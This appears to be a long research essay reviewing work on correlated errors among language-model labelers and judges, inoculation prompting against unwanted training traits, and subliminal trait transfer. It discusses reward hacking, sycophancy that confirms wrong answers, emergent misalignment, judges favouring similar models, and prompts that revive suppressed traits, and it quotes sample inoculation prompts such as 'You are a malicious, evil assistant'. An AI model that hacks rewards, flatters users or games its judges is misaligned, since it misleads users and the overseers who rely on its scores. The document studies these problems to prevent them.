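*Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) starts from the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of labelers' outputs vary together. The inverse of this matrix is the difference between two matrices. One is mostly zeros, and its nonzero entries mark direct links between labelers. The other has a very simple structure and arises because all the labelers respond to the same truth. Separating the two reveals the links, and F1 rose by up to 4.64 points over methods that assume independence.

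The paper's theorem guarantees that this separation has only one solution if there are at least 40.96 × d² × r² labelers, where d is the largest number of direct links that any labeler has, and r is a ratio reflecting how unequal the labelers' accuracies and correlations are. Since r can't be less than 1, this means at least 41 labelers even if none has more than one link. The method may work with fewer, but a developer with three or five rewriters can't rely on the theorem.

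Both methods also need most labelers to be unlinked. An error that every labeler shares affects all of them, just as the truth does, so the methods can't separate the two. *CARE* addresses this by allowing for several hidden influences on all the judges, such as an answer's quality and its length. But someone must then identify which influence is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the one that accounts for most of the shared variation, and they suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when that choice may be wrong.

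*CARE* can reduce shared errors considerably when its assumption holds. It lowered the average scoring error by up to 26.8 per cent compared with majority voting. In one test, each judge saw the correct reference answer and an "answer" that contained only a phrase such as "Thought process:". Majority voting accepted that phrase as correct 67 per cent of the time, and one version of *CARE* never did. When the phrase was "Step by step", the same version still accepted it 39 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for majority voting. A blind spot in one small topic is harder to correct, because it causes little of the variation across a whole dataset.

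Another approach is to examine how the labelers work instead of what they output. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2017) presents Coral, a system that reads the source code of labeling functions. In the paper's running example, the functions classify bone tumours in X-rays by area, by perimeter, or by a ratio calculated from perimeter and brightness. Coral traces the ratio back to the perimeter and links the two functions that depend on the perimeter. It finds these links without any data, and it improved F1 by up to 3.81 points over learning them from labels.

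Code analysis can miss links and find false ones. A tumour's area and perimeter tend to rise together, but Coral's analysis can't detect this if separate pieces of code calculate them. It also links two functions that share an input even if that input never changes and so can't cause a shared error. Language models have no readable rules of this kind. The nearest substitute is their known history, such as a common base model, training data or prompt, but developers often know little about the first two.

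Including the wrong links can do more damage than leaving all links out. In *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) wrote 135 labeling functions for film reviews and 85 for short biographies, each looking for one or two words. They used the true labels to pick the best-supported links, such as the one between "worth" and "not worth". Including more than a handful of these links made the final classifier worse than ignoring every link, by up to 8 points of ROC-AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive examples above negative ones. The links selected by Bach and colleagues' method also made it worse. Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that their labeling functions were already close to independent. They recommend comparing the alternatives on a small set of examples with true labels, although the method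 was designed to avoid human labeling.

### From labels to rewritten text

A rewriter produces sentences or paragraphs, and a majority vote can't combine them. Developers can turn each rewrite into labels by asking specific questions about it, such as whether the new prompt asks for the cheat or keeps the word "may". The formulas above then apply to each question separately. But a feature that nobody asks about gets no label. Another model will usually answer the questions, and its errors add to those of the rewriters.

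Comparing the outputs of two rewriters reveals most invented details, but it is weakest at revealing features that both missed. Two rewriters will seldom invent the same detail because there are countless possibilities, whereas there is only one way to leave a feature out. If both fail to notice an altered test file, both will leave the prompt unchanged, and their outputs will match perfectly.

Comparing rewriters with each other also can't reveal a shift in tone or certainty that they all share. If three rewriters each raise the certainty of a claim by 10 points on a 100-point scale, their versions will be equally certain. This is a realistic worry, since the three commercial models that Abdulhai and colleagues tested moved student essays in largely the same direction. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found a similar pattern in factual descriptions. Four language models from different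 companies answered questions about the features of 300 writing systems, and their answers departed from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to the web text that all four learned from, though similar training methods could also contribute.

Free text has one advantage over class labels. The original prompt and the response are both available, so a checker can compare a rewrite with its source instead of with other rewrites. That would expose a 10-point rise in certainty if the checker doesn't share the rewriters' bias. The same condition applies when a second model judges whether a rewrite is faithful.

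### How often language models share mistakes

The largest measurement covers more than 350 models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, counting only questions that both models got wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the two models chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

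Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and a mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on an answer marked wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter baseline. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. This isolates the agreement specific to that pair, but the baseline also includes errors common to every model, so the stricter measure can't detect them.

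A test's format can also create shared errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it came mainly from one small model. Rewriters don't choose between lettered options, so some of the overlap in errors on multiple-choice tests may not carry over to rewriting.

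Choosing models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' Helm data, sharing a developer was associated with 2 percentage points more agreement on errors, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with more than 5 points. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two, so a check of the models' known history would have missed the pair.

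Studies from 2026 express the overlap as an effective number of independent labelers. For k labelers whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Kohli's nine models came from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent labelers. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise that number above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

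The nine models, from seven families, also shared a systematic error. About half of the confusions on items that all nine got wrong were cases in which a model answered "contradiction" and the human majority did not. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Some items were ambiguous, so a "wrong" label sometimes meant only that the models agreed with a minority of the annotators, but the correlation remained high on items where at least 80 per cent of the annotators agreed.

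In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models on RewardBench, a set of paired answers where one answer in each pair is known to be better. Their results below all come from the same 400 pairs, and I have added Kohli's main result for comparison.

| Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
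| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
| Kohli's nine models (different task) | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five small models to the six large ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the three most accurate models alone were still more accurate. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the same three models averaged 71 per cent individually and only 68 per cent by majority vote, while the mixed panel of eleven did best, also at 71 per cent. Less correlated errors help, but they don't always make up for weak judges.

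The models' errors overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Nobody has established why the errors overlap. Question difficulty explains little of the overlap. In Kohli's main dataset, shared difficulty accounted for 7 to 14 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between large models almost unchanged on RewardBench. To test whether preference training causes the overlap, they also trained three small models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and the correlation fell slightly. Shared training text remains a plausible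 cause, but these studies didn't vary it.

### What shared mistakes do to judging and training

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect this overlap with its effects. Their measure, CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

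Two models that are each 90 per cent accurate on two-option questions would agree 82 per cent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91 per cent of the time, the measure is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. The full version uses the probabilities the models assign to each option, not only their final choices.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored lower than the Llama model, at 41 per cent against 51. A developer who grades a rewriter with a model similar to it could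 get too favourable a result, because the judge accepts errors it would make itself.

The training experiments bear on whether a trained model will correct its rewriter's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models improved more when their mistakes were less similar to the smaller models'. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. Some test questions were ones that the smaller model got wrong but a larger model trained on true answers got right. The larger model trained on the smaller one's answers got 72 per cent of these right. So a trained model can correct many of its teacher's mistakes if it already has the relevant knowledge, but it is less likely to correct a mistake it shares.

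Across 130 models, mistakes also became more similar as accuracy rose. These results are all correlations, and Goel and colleagues note that nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also making it less capable. They restricted the similarity measure to multiple-choice questions because methods for comparing free text are still immature, so they did not measure how far two rewriters leave the same things out of the prompts they write.

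### What a human-checked sample can find

The average correlation between rewriters' errors can be low even when they all fail on the same rare examples. Suppose ten rewriters each err independently on 10 per cent of examples and also all fail on a particular 0.1 per cent of the data. Their average error correlation is about 0.009, which gives an effective number of 9.3 independent rewriters out of 10. Yet in a dataset of a million examples, all ten would mislabel the same 1,000.

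Finding such a blind spot takes examples with trustworthy labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for estimating accuracy, identifying shared mistakes and choosing how to combine the votes. In one test, 100 labelled examples per dataset were enough for a method to choose between voting rules. Finding a rare blind spot is harder. A random sample of 500 contains no example from a blind spot that covers 0.1 per cent of the data with probability

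0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

so the check misses it 61 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of including even one example requires a sample of about 3,000. One example may look like an isolated slip, and a 95 per cent chance of including at least three, which might suggest a pattern, requires about 6,300. Conversely, if people check 500 examples and find no mistakes, a blind spot covering 0.6 per cent of the data would still have had a 5 per cent chance of escaping them.

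Developers can slightly improve their chance of finding the blind spot by checking only the answers that the rewriters didn't flag, since these include every answer the rewriters missed. If the unflagged answers make up 70 per cent of the data, the chance of not finding the blind spot falls from 61 to 49 per cent.

Sampling by subgroup can help much more. Suppose the blind spot lies entirely within a topic that makes up 1 per cent of the data, so it covers 10 per cent of that topic. A random sample of 500 includes about five examples from the topic. If developers instead divide the data into ten topics and check 50 examples from each, the chance of missing the blind spot is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. They can still estimate the overall error rate by weighting each topic's result by its share of the data.

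The gain depends on choosing subgroups where the mistakes are concentrated. If the blind spot is spread evenly over all ten topics, it covers 0.1 per cent of each, and the chance of missing it is 61 per cent again. If it lies in a topic that makes up half the data, the new plan is worse than a random sample, because that topic gets only 50 checks instead of about 250. The blind spot covers 0.2 per cent of the topic, so 50 checks have a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Equal samples from each subgroup therefore suit mistakes in small, recognisable groups, and a large random sample helps catch the others.

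Language models' errors tend to cluster. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) built simple text filters that catch mistakes in specialised formats such as compiler code and chemical formulas. For one model and one format, three filters caught 51.7 per cent of all errors, and a single filter that looked for three non-existent operations matched 35 per cent. This suggests checking in stages, where people look for a common feature among the first mistakes they find, then search the rest of the data for it. The method can't find a cluster until someone has found an example from it, and there is no compiler to confirm which free-form prompts are wrong.

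It is also natural to check examples on which the rewriters disagree, but people have to check some on which the rewriters agree too. In Kohli's main dataset, the majority vote was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 items. Checking only the 681 items with some disagreement would have caught about 251 of those errors and missed the 29 on which all nine models gave the same wrong label.

People can share blind spots too. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the figure for the nine models. An annotator with no medical training may miss the same subtle flattery in a medical answer that the rewriters miss, and a larger sample wouldn't correct that.

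## Experiments that put known errors into training prompts

To measure how sorting mistakes affect a trained model, researchers need data in which they know every correct label and can make some labels wrong. Dymkiewicz and colleagues built such data to test a method they call stratified inoculation prompting. The method requires deciding whether a response shows the unwanted trait, which a rewriter also has to do, although their experiments don't include a rewriter.

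Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt before every example, so good behaviour never appears in training without a request for bad behaviour in front of it. In stratified inoculation, developers pick a small set of responses they are confident are clean and pair them with varied ordinary prompts. All the remaining responses, including any the developers are unsure about, get the inoculation prompt.

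### Six pairs of traits

Each of the six setups combines a trait the model should learn with one it should not. Dymkiewicz and colleagues prepared 5,000 pairs of responses for each setup. In each pair, both responses answer the same request, but the "mixed" response shows both traits and the "clean" one shows only the wanted trait. In the finance setup, for example, a user asks whether to leave a $5,000 emergency fund in a savings account. The mixed response recommends leveraged funds, which magnify the market's gains and losses. The clean response recommends an insured savings account or a Treasury bill. Both use technical vocabulary, which is the wanted trait.

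| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Leakage, same prompt on all | Leakage, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | Introducing itself | Sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) | 50.7 | 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | French | Capital letters throughout | 31.1 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Historical background | Dangerous extreme-sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 |
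| OLMo 2 (32B) | Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | Advice that depends on circumstances | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 |
| Average | | | 52.9 | 22.4 |

A training run has about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. Only 250 distinct examples, equal to 5 per cent of that total, are clean. Each appears five times, so clean examples make up 1,250 of the 5,000, or 25 per cent. The other 3,750 have mixed responses, each under the inoculation prompt, which in the finance setup is "You give reckless financial advice."

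The clean responses get four kinds of ordinary prompt in roughly equal numbers. Some prompts are neutral, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and some state an unrelated fact, for example that honey stays edible for a long time. Others ask for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and the rest quote the inoculation prompt and tell the model to reject it. A response can have a different prompt each time it appears. The loss is computed only on the responses, so the prompts serve only as context.

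After training, Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the models with six kinds of prompt that do not ask for the unwanted trait. Some, such as "You give thorough financial advice", are close to the inoculation prompt. Others share a word with it, such as a prompt about a driving instructor who warns against reckless manoeuvres. Language models scored each response for the trait from 0 to 100, except in the capitals setup, where the score is the percentage of letters in capitals. Leakage is the average score, so a leakage of 22.4 doesn't mean that 22.4 per cent of responses were bad. Models trained only on clean responses averaged 15.8, so zero isn't a realistic target.

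Stratified inoculation reduced leakage in all six setups. It also reduced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly on unrelated questions. In the finance setup, the share of harmful answers to such questions fell from 28.5 to 12.6 per cent.

A separate comparison isolates the prompts' contribution to the improvement. Three groups of models were trained on the same requests and responses, without repetition, and differed only in the prompts on the 250 clean examples. Leakage averaged about 53 when those examples had the inoculation prompt, 43 when they all had the standard helpful-assistant prompt, and 35 when they had varied ordinary prompts. Switching from the inoculation prompt to varied ordinary prompts on one example in twenty therefore reduced leakage by about 18 points. In the poetry setup, however, using a single ordinary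 prompt raised leakage from 20 to 30.

### What sorting errors do

Dymkiewicz and colleagues simulated sorting errors by keeping the request and the prompt but swapping the response for its partner. A mixed response under an ordinary prompt simulates a miss, and a clean response under the inoculation prompt simulates a false alarm.

| Share swapped | Positions changed by misses | Leakage with misses | Positions changed by false alarms | Leakage with false alarms | Leakage with both |
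|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 5% | 60 | 29.7 | 188 | 21.7 | 27.1 |
| 25% | 310 | 43.8 | 938 | 20.9 | 37.8 |
| 50% | 625 | 58.9 | 1,875 | 20.1 | 52.1 |

The two error rates have different denominators. The miss rate is a share of the 250 supposedly clean examples, so a 5 per cent miss rate is about 12 examples. Each example appears five times, so these fill 60 of the 5,000 positions. The false-alarm rate is a share of the 3,750 inoculated positions, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate is 188 positions.

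Overall accuracy is a very poor guide to leakage here. The training set has 4,000 distinct examples, so a sorter whose only mistakes were 12 misses would be 99.7 per cent accurate, and one whose only mistakes were 1,875 false alarms would be 53 per cent accurate. But leakage is higher with the first sorter (29.7) than with the second (20.1).

This is because the two mistakes affect different prompts. A miss pairs reckless advice with "You are a helpful assistant", or even with an instruction not to give reckless advice, and the model will be given prompts like these in use. A false alarm only teaches the model to sometimes disobey requests for reckless advice.

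Further measurements support this explanation. As false alarms rose from 0 to 50 per cent, the unwanted trait became weaker under the inoculation prompt, roughly in proportion to the share of mixed responses that remained under that prompt. Average leakage under ordinary prompts barely changed, and the models kept the wanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues suggest adding false alarms on purpose, so that people who know the inoculation prompt can't use it as effectively to bring out the unwanted trait.

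A real sorting error changes only the prompt in front of a fixed response, but a swap also changes how many bad responses the data contains. With 1,875 false alarms, the number of bad responses halves, but leakage falls by only 2.3 points. With 60 misses, the number of bad responses rises by less than 2 per cent, but leakage rises by 7.3 points. So leakage depends much more on the prompt in front of a bad response than on the total number of bad responses.

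This suggests that a rewriter should ask for the unwanted trait whenever it is unclear whether the response shows it. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance in any of their settings when they put inoculation prompts on entirely clean data, although a model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general. A rewriter that often asked for the trait in unclear cases would also leave fewer clean examples under ordinary prompts. The false-alarm experiment doesn't measure the effect of this, because it kept 250 such examples throughout.

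### Repeating a small clean set

Repetition can make up for a shortage of clean examples. Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured leakage on a scale where 0 is the level of the untrained model and 100 is the level of a model trained on mixed responses without inoculation. With only 50 clean examples, repeating them until they filled half the training positions lowered leakage by 25 points compared with using each one once. With 250, doing the same lowered it by 13 points. Repeating 250 examples five times lowered leakage by 1.8 points more than using 1,250 different clean examples once each.

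More repetition isn't always better. Repeating the 250 examples to fill half of the positions instead of a quarter raised leakage by 2.3 points, and much of the rise came from the finance setup. Repetition also doesn't dilute sorting errors. If 5 per cent of the clean set is actually mixed, 5 per cent of the positions under ordinary prompts hold bad responses, however often the set repeats. Dymkiewicz and colleagues did not vary repetition and errors together, so it is unclear whether a missed example does more damage when the model sees it five times.

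Developers could also discard the mixed responses and train only on the clean ones. One pass through the 250 clean examples gave an average leakage of 21, about the same as stratified inoculation, but the model learned much less of the wanted trait. It scored 56, compared with 97 for stratified inoculation, on a scale where 100 is the result of training on 5,000 clean examples. Repeating the 250 examples about twenty times raised the score to 91, but in the finance setup, 287 of 600 test responses were too garbled to score. The mixed responses are therefore worth keeping because they teach the wanted trait, provided that the prompts that precede them are right.

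These results also change where human checking is most useful. Finding a rare blind spot in a whole dataset can take thousands of checks, as the earlier calculations showed. In stratified inoculation, a bad response that the rewriter fails to recognise does harm only if it gets into the clean set, and people can read all 250 responses there. They don't need to find every bad response elsewhere, because everything outside the clean set gets the inoculation prompt.

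But a small clean set may leave out whole topics. In the French setup, Dymkiewicz and colleagues took the clean examples from different sources, including school mathematics problems, and kept the mixed responses the same. Capitals remained rare with every source, at about 4 per cent of letters. That is encouraging, but writing in capitals looks the same on every subject. It is much less certain whether clean answers about savings would teach a model to give safe advice about medicines.

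### Random mistakes and real ones

All of these errors were random. Dymkiewicz and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test structured errors, such as a classifier missing subtle cases of the trait or misjudging examples from particular subject areas. The theory suggests that such blind spots are more dangerous than random errors.

Even the results with random errors, which should be the easiest to correct, give little reason to expect that a trained model will correct its rewriter. If the models had simply reproduced the mixture of responses under ordinary prompts, leakage would have been about 26, 38 and 54 at the three miss rates, taking 85 as the score of a model trained on mixed responses without inoculation. The measured figures are four to six points higher. The comparison is rough because the score of 85 comes from a single ordinary prompt rather than all six kinds,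 but it shows no sign of correction.

Real misses would also differ from the simulated ones. In five of the six setups, Dymkiewicz and colleagues kept only pairs in which the mixed response scored at least 50 for the unwanted trait (70 in the setups with harmful advice) and the clean response scored at most 30. This filter removed borderline responses, where a real classifier makes many of its mistakes. A subtle miss might raise leakage less than a blatant one.

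Errors concentrated in one subject would be harder to see in the average leakage score, which covers 50 test requests per setup. If misses in one subject raised the score by 40 points on five of those requests and didn't change it on the rest, the average would rise by only 4 points, less than it rose with 12 random misses.

Related evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed reward hacking as well as or better than realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

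### How accurate the wording must be

A rewriter that sorts every response correctly can still describe the unwanted trait badly. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), who developed inoculation independently of Wichers and colleagues and also called their paper *Inoculation Prompting*, tested how much the wording matters. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment, and put one of four prompts before the training examples:

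- a general description, "You are a malicious, evil assistant";
- a specific one, which said that the model's code often has a subtle error;
- a placebo with nearly the same text as the specific prompt, but no mention of errors;
- a meaningless string of characters.

The general and specific prompts prevented most of the misalignment, but the placebo and the meaningless string did not. The placebo differed from the specific prompt in little except the description of the fault, so the result is good evidence that the description matters.

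In another experiment, they mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 of secure code, and added a special string to the user's request only in the insecure examples. The model learned to misbehave when it saw the string. A prompt calling the model malicious and evil was now only partly correct, and it worked much less well than before. A prompt saying that the model was evil only when the request contained an unusual token did work, even though it didn't say which token. A rewriter may therefore need to describe when a behaviour occurs as well as what it is.

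However, an inoculation prompt doesn't always have to describe the training data accurately. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This caused some emergent misalignment, and the "malicious, evil" prompt reduced it, even though the answers were neither malicious nor evil. In an online discussion of the work by Wichers and colleagues, someone who had worked on the project gave an explanation consistent with this result. They said that inoculation works by requesting worse behaviour than the data shows, so that training doesn't push the model to become worse, rather than by making the instructions match the responses.

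The trained model also has to understand the prompt. Tan and colleagues taught a small model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on this invented association worked as inoculation after the model had learned it, but not before. A rewriter's description of a trait could therefore be correct but do little good if the trained model doesn't understand its terms.

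Wichers and colleagues tested prompts that misdescribed the pattern in the training data. They trained a model to predict restaurant ratings from reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a high rating and every other review had a low one. The inoculation prompt told the model to rate reviews that mention ambiance more highly. At test time, without the prompt, the model relied much less on the false pattern. When the prompt named the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, the model performed much worse.

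A prompt that describes a related behaviour instead of the error itself can be just as ineffective. In another experiment, a model trained to praise users and confirm their answers to maths problems also learned to confirm wrong answers. Training prompts that asked for praise reduced praise, but most left the model at least as willing to confirm wrong answers. Prompts stating that the user's answer was correct worked better. A rewriter that described flattery as "praise" could leave the more serious problem, confirming wrong answers, in place.

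Even the successful prompts may have achieved less than this test suggests. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the maths test to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake, though a helpful model should.

### When any fixed prompt seems to work

Some of the apparent benefit may come from removing the prompt at test time, regardless of what the prompt describes. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) point out that a model trained with a fixed sentence in every prompt can learn to show its new behaviour mainly when that sentence is present, which they call conditionalization. Researchers who then test the model without the sentence will see less of everything it learned, good or bad.

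In several of their seven setups, prompts unrelated to the data suppressed traits. With insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment, contrary to what Tan and colleagues found with their placebo. Training with one neutral prompt and testing with another also had a noticeable effect. But when the data combined Spanish with capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the model show both traits more strongly on new questions.

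Riché and Warncke conclude that only part of inoculation's effect comes from using a fixed prompt. The size of this part depends on the setup, and they can't determine it exactly. Their experiments used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and one training run per data point, so single results deserve caution.

Other comparisons suggest that the wording itself has an effect. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the unwanted behaviour, such as a ban on C# code, did much worse than relevant ones. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts asking for the trait reduced emergent misalignment more than placebo prompts did in models with 6.9 billion parameters. The strongest prompt cut it from about 7 per cent to 0.2 or 0.3 per cent.

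Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found the same mixture of effects without using prompts. An inoculation adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to produce the unwanted trait. Researchers attach it during fine-tuning and then remove it. An adapter with random weights did not help. One trained on an unrelated trait helped in several setups, but much less than one trained on the unwanted trait.

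Riché and Warncke replaced a single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, much as a context rewriter writes a new prompt for each example. The wanted trait usually recovered, because the model could no longer tie it to one fixed sentence, but in most setups more of the unwanted trait also came back. In a setup based on reward hacking, rewording removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. A rewriter that varies its phrasing may therefore protect less well than the single hand-written sentences used in most inoculation experiments, even if all its descriptions are correct.

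### Screening prompts before training

Developers can check a prompt's strength without training a model on it. Wichers and colleagues gave each candidate prompt to the untrained model and measured how much of the unwanted behaviour the model produced. They then correlated that amount with how well the prompt worked as inoculation.

| Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Mixtral model) | 0.57 |
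| Confirming wrong maths answers | 0.57 |
| Rating reviews by a false pattern | 0.90 |
| Toxic replies on Reddit | 0.69 |

A correlation of 0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between prompts, and one of 0.90 for about four fifths. The comparison included some neutral and unrelated prompts, so part of the correlation reflects the gap between relevant and irrelevant wording. That makes the test better at rejecting bad prompts than at ranking good ones. On the maths task, every prompt that worked as inoculation increased sycophancy in the untrained model, but three prompts that increased it a great deal didn't work well.

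The test can also reject a good prompt. Including an example of a cheating solution in the prompt caused no reward hacking in the untrained Mixtral model but still worked well in training. Developers also need a way to measure the unwanted behaviour, which they may not have if the behaviour is subtle.

The type of training may affect how specific the prompt must be. Mallen, one of Wichers's co-authors, notes that general prompts have worked well at Anthropic in on-policy reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own fresh attempts. Fine-tuning on fixed examples needed quite specific prompts for the best results. A rewriter has an advantage in this kind of fine-tuning because it can read each cheat before describing it.

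### Behaviour that returns

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in the model, ready to reappear under prompts that merely resemble the one used in training. Riché and colleagues tested this in three setups with several kinds of system prompt, none of which asks for bad behaviour:

- a denial, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant";
- a sentence of the same shape, such as "You are a surprising, mysterious assistant";
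- a harmless sentence with a shared keyword, such as a remark that good and evil are hard to define;
- a role from the subject area of the training data, such as a job in an adventure sports shop.

Across the three setups, all four kinds of trigger brought the behaviour back in models trained with inoculation prompts. The denial is the most worrying, because a developer might well add such a sentence as a safety measure. The basic version of the inoculation adapter created no new triggers, perhaps because removing the adapter leaves no sentence for a later prompt to resemble. Two versions that were more elaborate created some weaker triggers.

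Testing with one ordinary prompt can miss most of the leakage. In the French setup of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, the model trained with ordinary inoculation scored 11.5 for capitals under the standard helpful-assistant prompt, about a third of its 31.1 average across the six kinds of test prompt.

The kinds of ordinary prompts used for the clean examples also affect how far the behaviour spreads. Dymkiewicz and colleagues left out one kind of prompt at a time and divided its share among the others. Leakage rose by 2.0 points without the instructions to reject the inoculation prompt and by 1.5 without the requests for the opposite behaviour. Leaving out neutral prompts or unrelated facts made no clear difference. The most useful contrasts therefore seem to be prompts that address the same subject as the inoculation prompt but call for good behaviour. A rewriter could supply these, but if it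 mistakenly put one in front of a bad response, the model would learn to misbehave even when told not to.

Stratified inoculation doesn't remove the behaviour either. After stratified training in the French setup, the inoculation prompt still produced capitals in 90.6 per cent of letters, while other requests for capitals produced only 14.0 per cent. The model had tied the trait more to the prompt's wording than to the idea of writing in capitals. A rewriter that varied the wording would create more prompts that trigger the trait, and a user's request would be more likely to resemble one of them. No experiment described here measures that risk.

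### Telling the model about its labeler

Another proposal is to include a note in the training prompt saying who or what labeled the example, how confident the labeler is, and which biases the labeler may have, instead of stating flatly that a response contains a cheat. The hope is that the model will then treat doubtful examples as weaker evidence about how it should behave.

No experiment has tested the proposal yet. If every example carried the same note, the note couldn't help the model tell the mislabeled examples from the rest. A note would be more informative if it appeared only where the labeler is unreliable. For instance, developers who knew that a rewriter often missed flattery in medical answers could say so before medical answers only. But developers can't warn the model about a blind spot they haven't found, and once they have found it, they can instead put the inoculation prompt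 on all the doubtful answers, as in stratified inoculation. Describing a judge's weaknesses in detail could also teach the model to produce answers the judge rates highly instead of doing the task well.

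## Experiments in which a biased model paraphrases faithfully

Comparing each rewritten prompt with its response could, in principle, reveal all the mistakes in the experiments above. But a rewriter may have a preference that affects only its choice between equally accurate wordings, and this comparison would miss it. Research on subliminal learning, in which a trait passes between models through data that doesn't mention it, suggests that the trained model can pick up such a preference.

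*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) describes a model that came to prefer owls after training on number sequences from a model that preferred owls. Misaligned behaviour could pass between models in the same way. As in weak-to-strong generalisation, a student model learns from a teacher model's data.

In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested a teacher that must paraphrase ordinary sentences without changing their meaning. This task is much closer to a rewriter's work than generating number sequences, which have little in common with training prompts.

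### Paraphrases from a model that loves dolphins

Gisler and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, constantly thought about that animal and should fill its answers with that love. A neutral teacher had no system prompt. Both paraphrased the same 1,000 sentences, which had nothing to do with animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. The researchers instructed the teacher to paraphrase faithfully and told it that its views on the content were irrelevant.

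Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and Gisler and colleagues discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also discarded refusals, comments about the task and any paraphrase with a word linked to the animal. For dolphins, the banned words included "ocean", "swim" and "dive".

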